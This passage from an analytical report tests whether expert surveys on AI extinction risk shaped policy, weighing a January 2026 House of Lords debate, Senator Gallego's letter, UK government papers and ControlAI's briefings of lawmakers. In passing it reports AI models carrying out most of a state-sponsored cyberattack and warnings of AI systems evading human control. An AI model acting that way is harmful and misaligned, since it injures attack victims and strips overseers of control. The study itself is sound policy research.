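
- "Who answered", or some other sign that the figure describes respondents and not the profession.
- "At least" or "or more" in front of or after the percentage.
- The outcome besides extinction, in whatever plain words suit the audience.
- The year in which the researchers answered, which may be well before the year of publication.
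- For a personal estimate such as Hubinger's, his name, his deadline and the fact that he was giving his own opinion.

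## Testing whether the figure influenced policy

Lord Strasburger's sentence about "a majority" of AI researchers proves uptake but not influence, because people quote research for several reasons.

In the 1970s Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use social science, described three ways they use it. Sometimes officials facing a decision look for a finding and act on it. More often, she thought, research spreads slowly and changes what people regard as a problem, until nobody can name the study responsible. Politicians also use research as ammunition for a position they already hold, which Weiss considered legitimate as long as nobody distorts the findings.

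Five questions help to tell these uses apart.

1. Did the speaker hold the position before meeting the figure? If so, the figure may have strengthened the position but can't have caused it.
2. Does the demand depend on the figure? An investigator can delete the sentence and see whether the argument still works.
3. Did opponents or ministers answer it? People seldom rebut a number that nobody is relying on.
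4. Does it appear in bills, findings or official reports? Officials have to defend what they put there.
5. What else happened at the time? A resignation or a cyberattack may explain the demand just as well.

### The Lords debate of January 2026

Strasburger had spoken about the danger 14 months before he cited the survey. He said in *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (Strasburger, 2024), a speech on a committee report of the same name, that his main concern was people losing control of AI, which might then eliminate or enslave them. He relied on a conversation with Geoffrey Hinton and on the committee's admission that the likelihood was "non-zero". He cited no survey of researchers, although the 2022 results had been public for more than two years.

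He was therefore already worried, but he later came to see the risk as larger. In November 2024 he asked the minister about a risk he called "a small one". In January 2026, right after quoting the survey, he told the House of Lords that the probabilities were "not even near zero". He also went from asking in 2024 what the government was doing to calling a moratorium and binding international regulation "our only hope" in 2026.

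Strasburger's speech gives the strongest evidence of influence of any speech in the trail, because the figure appears right beside a recorded change of position. But nobody knows when he first saw the survey, and the idea of a moratorium came from Lord Hunt, who had put it in the question for debate. Strasburger also seems to have reused his old speech, since both versions include Hinton's joke that it's a good time to be 76. He may simply have added the survey to an argument he had already written.

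Strasburger's argument in the January speech would still work without the survey. He also cited warnings from company leaders and academics, and described how an AI might improve itself too quickly for people to intervene. He said that even a 1 percent risk would be unthinkable in aviation, and by that standard Karger and colleagues' median of 3 percent would have supported his case as well as a majority at 10 percent. In 2024 he had made the same argument without a number, saying that even a very low probability was no excuse for relying on hope.

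A number the speaker doesn't need might still persuade the people listening. The table shows what the ten speakers before the minister relied on.

| Speaker | Experts cited | Probability of catastrophe | View of a moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis | None | For |
| Neville-Jones | None | None | Desirable, but not possible soon |
| Strasburger | The survey, Hinton | At least 10%; 5 to 20% | For |
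| Tarassenko | Hinton, Yann LeCun, Amodei, Hassabis | None | Unenforceable |
| Bishop of Hereford | Amodei | None | For |
| Stevenson | None | None | Against suppressing development |
| Foster | Hassabis, Hinton | None | For |
| Patel | Technology company heads in general | None | Will not work |
| Clement-Jones | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Anthropic's chief executive | None | For a ban until development is safe |
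| Markham | "Serious and knowledgeable people" | "10% or so" | Against a one-sided one |

Six of the ten cited particular AI scientists or company heads, and one cited a survey. Five wanted a moratorium or something close to it. The other five mostly doubted that anyone could agree on one or enforce it. None of them argued that Strasburger's probabilities were too high.

Lord Markham, a Conservative, is the most useful speaker for this test because he accepted the figure but still rejected the policy. He said everyone would agree that a risk of 10 percent or so was "pretty significant", but opposed a one-sided moratorium because North Korea or al-Qaeda might build superintelligence first. Better evidence for the figure would not have changed his position. He may have got the figure from Strasburger, who had spoken half an hour earlier, but the phrase "serious and knowledgeable people" sounds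 more like a reference to Amodei or Hinton than to a survey.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government without mentioning a survey or a probability. She addressed Lord Stevenson's question about the communications regulator, Ofcom, and the remarks by Baronesses Foster and Neville-Jones on cyberattacks. She acknowledged that peers had repeatedly raised the issue of AI escaping human control, and in response pointed to research at the government's AI Security Institute and a £15 million fund for alignment work. She said she could not speculate about further legislation, and did not say whether the government would seek a moratorium.

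The minister's silence about the survey is only weak evidence that it had no effect. Strasburger had not asked her about it, and ministers tend to respond to the questions they are asked. The Lords do not vote at the end of a short debate of this kind, so the figure could not have changed a decision that afternoon.

Ministers had also accepted by then that the danger deserved attention. The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for peers, quotes a December 2025 written answer by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, saying that many experts take loss of control seriously. He appealed to expert opinion, as Strasburger did, but gave no percentage.

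Peers had many other reasons to worry that January. Hunt quoted a warning Amodei had issued that week, and he and Foster both noted that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said at Davos he would support a pause if everyone else joined. Foster described a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack in which Anthropic's model had done 80 to 90 percent of the work by itself. In his question for the earlier debate, on January 8, Lord Fairfax quoted the head of MI5, who had warned in October 2025 of AI systems that might evade human control. A warning from the security service seems a more likely reason for peers to call a debate than a survey from 2022.

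Government policy had meanwhile moved away from what the campaigners wanted. In 2024, Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. By December 2025, according to the Library, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, was considering action in specific areas instead of one large AI bill.

### Gallego's letter

The second test is easy to apply to Senator Ruben Gallego's letter, because he wrote that Congress could act without settling disagreements about probabilities. The forecast in the passages his office quoted is about the benefits of AI, which one estimate put at up to 7 percent of world GDP, or nearly $7 trillion, over ten years. He proposed that the new committee study, among other things, AI's effects on workers, children, elections, privacy and the energy supply, all of which would be worth studying even if the chance of extinction were zero.

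Gallego's staff also gave the main rival explanation when they said in the press release that the letter followed news reports of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate in a reply to Coxon, so Gallego probably heard about the resignation and the estimate at about the same time, and we can't tell from the dates which one influenced him. The cyberattack by OpenAI's agents may also have influenced him. Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about it that same month.

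Members of Congress were already voicing fears of destruction by AI in April, five months before Hubinger's post. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a news report on a House roundtable that month, describes members worrying about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from most customers because of its hacking abilities. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI would kill us but that the government should seriously fund safety research. The report attributes no probability to either man.

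Hawley used Hubinger's number in a letter about a cyberattack, and Gallego used it to introduce a request for a committee. They attached the same new number to different demands within a few weeks, so they were probably using it to support positions they already held. The best check would be what Gallego had said about AI before September 2026. Even if the number did influence him, it was one man's estimate and had nothing to do with the AI Impacts surveys.

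### Expert probabilities in official documents

If the surveys had the slow effect that Weiss described, signs of it should appear in the papers that officials write for ministers and legislators. The British government published two such papers before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

The first was *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper. *Frontier AI* cited some surveys of "published machine learning researchers" in which the median respondent saw a greater than 10 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035, and noted that critics had found fault with these surveys. The description fits the people AI Impacts contacts, so its surveys were probably among them. If so, British officials knew of the survey in 2023 and chose to quote a forecast of when the technology would arrive rather than the probability of catastrophe.

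In the passage reproduced in the forum post *UK government publishes frontier AI capabilities and risks*, the government gave no number for the likelihood of losing control of AI. It wrote that this likelihood "remains controversial", and that many experts think it very low while many others consider it a real possibility.

In the second paper, *Future risks of frontier AI*, the UK Government Office for Science was more critical of surveys. It noted that surveys of AI experts since the early 1970s have used different questions and definitions, and can suffer from small samples, poor design and selection bias. Critics made much the same complaints about the 2022 edition. The office consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that nobody could rule out an existential threat from future AI, but that many experts thought one "highly unlikely".

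That conclusion and the campaigners' claim can both be true, because the survey's respondents disagreed so widely. In 2022 a quarter of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while nearly half put it at 10 percent or more.

A few months later, in the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), the Communications and Digital Committee repeated the survey result, citing the discussion paper in a footnote. The committee wrote that some surveys of "industry respondents" predicted a 10 percent chance of human-level intelligence by 2035. It had changed published researchers to industry respondents and "greater than 10%" to 10 percent, and had left out the mention of critics.

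Someone searching for the popular claim could also mistake this 10 percent for it. The figure appears in an official report, in a chapter on risk, next to the word "surveys", but it is the chance that a technology will exist by a certain date.

The committee described the danger itself as a "remote chance". It considered existential risks almost certain not to materialize within three years and highly likely not to within ten. On the standard scale used by British intelligence analysts, "remote chance" means up to about 5 percent, which would put the committee at or below the survey's usual median. But "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent, which would leave a 10 to 20 percent chance of disaster within ten years. The committee was probably using the terms more loosely, so converting its judgment into a percentage would be misleading.

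| Document | When human-level AI might arrive | How likely a catastrophe is |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI*, 2023 | Over 10% chance by 2035, from surveys | "Controversial" |
| *Future risks of frontier AI*, 2023 | Even chance by some year from 2040 to 2068, from surveys | "Highly unlikely", in the view of many experts |
| Lords committee report, 2024 | 10% chance by 2035, from surveys | "Remote chance" |
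| Lords Library briefing, January 2026 | – | Uncertain |

In these passages, officials quote survey numbers for when the technology will arrive but describe the chance of disaster in words. They may have trusted researchers more to predict the pace of their own field than the fate of humanity. That choice is defensible, although researchers have had to make large revisions to their forecast dates.

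The Lords committee cited the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction in a footnote about comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war. Its argument relied more on its witnesses than on any survey. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. Russell thought they were a piece of the puzzle and could not be certain that the missing pieces would take more than 20 years. The committee advised the government to monitor every possibility without letting existential risk distract it from more immediate problems.

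In his 2024 speech, Strasburger responded to that advice. He complained that the committee had devoted seven of its 259 paragraphs to existential risk. He quoted the paragraph right after the one with the 10 percent survey figure, but did not mention the figure.

Ministers have taken the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit, more seriously than the surveys. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, cited the 2025 edition in a Munich speech that year and called losing control of advanced AI potentially "catastrophic". The Lords Library used the same edition to explain that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI will be able to undermine human control, and that policymakers face great uncertainty about how likely this is. A percentage in the 2026 edition would therefore be more likely to reach ministers than one in a peer's speech,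 which makes that edition an important place to look for the survey.

### ControlAI's briefings

Foster thanked ControlAI in the January 29 debate, as Hunt and Fairfax did when they opened their debates that month. The campaign group had therefore helped at least three peers who wanted action on AI, though perhaps not with the wording of their speeches.

ControlAI's own account of its work, García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes meetings she held as a policy adviser there between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the lawmakers were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three agreed to back the group's campaign publicly, which meant acknowledging AI as an extinction risk and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems.

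The survey is not among her key talking points. She starts with the 2023 statement on extinction risk, because legislators are likely to demand proof from a campaigner who simply asserts the danger. Then she shows them the list of signatories and lets them look for names they know. One remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She also uses opinion polls of the British public, comparisons with safety rules for bridges, drugs and aircraft, and recent newspaper articles, which legislators often ask to keep. Some legislators may have seen the survey in those articles.

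At least one of García Martínez's talking points did appear in the January debate. She recommends quoting Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3 percent of how AI systems work, and Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that Anthropic's chief executive admits "we understand only 3%". He may have found the remark himself, since it comes from a public podcast, but he also described ControlAI's campaign and proposals, so the group is a probable source.

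None of this connects ControlAI to the survey. The one peer who cited the survey was not among the two who thanked the group on January 29. Advocacy may have helped spread the personal estimates, however. *Cheat sheet*, an advocacy handout for people meeting legislators, lists Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent among its "key stats to drop", along with the number of people who signed the extinction statement. This version mentions a declaration from February 2026, so it is too late to be Fairfax's source for the same range in January.

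García Martínez's results are the closest evidence here to a measure of influence on legislators, because they record public commitments made after briefings, but she is a campaigner reporting her own success. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation, and she initially looked for people interested in AI. She doesn't say how many would have signed without a briefing. The campaign had over 100 parliamentary supporters by December 2025, according to the Lords Library, but signing carries much less political risk than voting against the government.

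Her account does explain how a statistic could get into a speech without anyone checking it. MPs have three to five staff, who mostly deal with constituents, and some peers have none. Between 80 and 85 percent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. A peer with no staff is unlikely to look up how many people answered one wording of a survey question.

ControlAI then took the campaign to Washington, where it claims to have briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. That total doesn't separate elected members from staff or show what any of them did afterwards.

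### Evidence on persuasion

Researchers can directly test whether information about AI risk can change people's minds, which is a separate question from whether it changed a policy. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured the opinions of a Harvard audience on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the danger of superhuman AI. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study.

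About 180 people attended. An anonymous poll was answered by 129 people beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the two men could match both sets of answers for 89 people. Among them, 29 raised their estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The median rose from the 40 to 60 percent band to the 60 to 80 percent band, but the mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, so the median makes the shift look larger than it was.

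Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. If legislators are mostly newcomers, as García Martínez found, a good talk might sway them more than it would researchers. In Field's study, AI experts who read a short text on the subject did not clearly change their opinions.

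The Harvard study can't show much more than this. Its audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it had no comparison group. Soares and Kestin acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk, and they did not report whether the change lasted. On the question closest to policy, whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, 93 percent agreed before the talk and 96 percent afterwards, so agreement had little room to rise.

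Above all, the audience heard an hour of argument. Testing the popular claim would require an experiment that randomly assigned people to read the survey result, Hinton's estimate, the signed statement or nothing about experts. Participants would then say how likely they think a catastrophe is and whether they support a particular law. Researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or some 6,300 in all, to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in support for a law that half of people favor.

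ControlAI could test the survey's effect on legislators by mentioning it in half its briefings and leaving it out of the others. But with 70 lawmakers, it could reliably detect only a difference of around 30 percentage points or more in the share who sign its campaign statement. An experiment on the public is more feasible, and would at least show whether the survey sentence has an effect that a list of famous names does not.

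Researchers could also collect every speech on AI in a legislature since 2022 and record, by fixed rules, which experts each speaker cited, any probability given and the policy demanded. The table of ten speeches is a tiny example. Those peers tended to cite named experts rather than surveys, and the two who gave a probability disagreed about the policy. With several years of speeches, researchers could check whether legislators ask for stronger measures after they first cite the figure, and whether colleagues who never cite it change just as much over the same period. If both groups change by a similar amount, the figure is probably not the reason.

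### Influence or decoration

A good case for influence would rest on how the debate changed over several years, not on any single vote. In the spring of 2023 the figure reached readers of the New York Times and Time and an online audience of millions. That autumn, British officials were probably quoting another result from the same series of surveys. By 2026 a peer who opposed a one-sided moratorium treated a risk of about 10 percent as common ground, and Strasburger no longer called the danger small. We would expect these changes if the figure had slowly made extinction a respectable subject, as Weiss described.

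Several other things would have had the same effect as the figure. Hinton left Google to warn about AI, hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement, and the models themselves became much more capable. The claim that the figure influenced policy without leaving a trace is also untestable unless it implies something that could turn out to be false. One such prediction is that legislators who encountered the figure in 2023 became worried earlier than similar colleagues who didn't.

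There is more direct evidence that the figure was decoration. Strasburger was worried before he cited the survey, and by his own standard even a 1 percent risk was too high. Markham accepted the number and still said no. The minister did not address it, and government scientists had criticized surveys of this kind. Using different talking points, ControlAI won over a third of the lawmakers it briefed, and Gallego told Congress to act whatever the probability. Decoration is the better explanation for Strasburger and Gallego, although the change between Strasburger's two speeches leaves some doubt in his case.

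The figure may have helped some people publicly defend a position they had already reached for other reasons. García Martínez found that parliamentarians hesitate to speak on an issue unless they can explain it in their own words, and "half of AI researchers" is easy to remember.

The 2023 discussion paper is the best place to look for stronger evidence, because its drafters probably knew the survey and had to decide what to take from it. A freedom of information request for their drafts and comments could show whether they considered including the extinction result and why they left it out of the passage on surveys.
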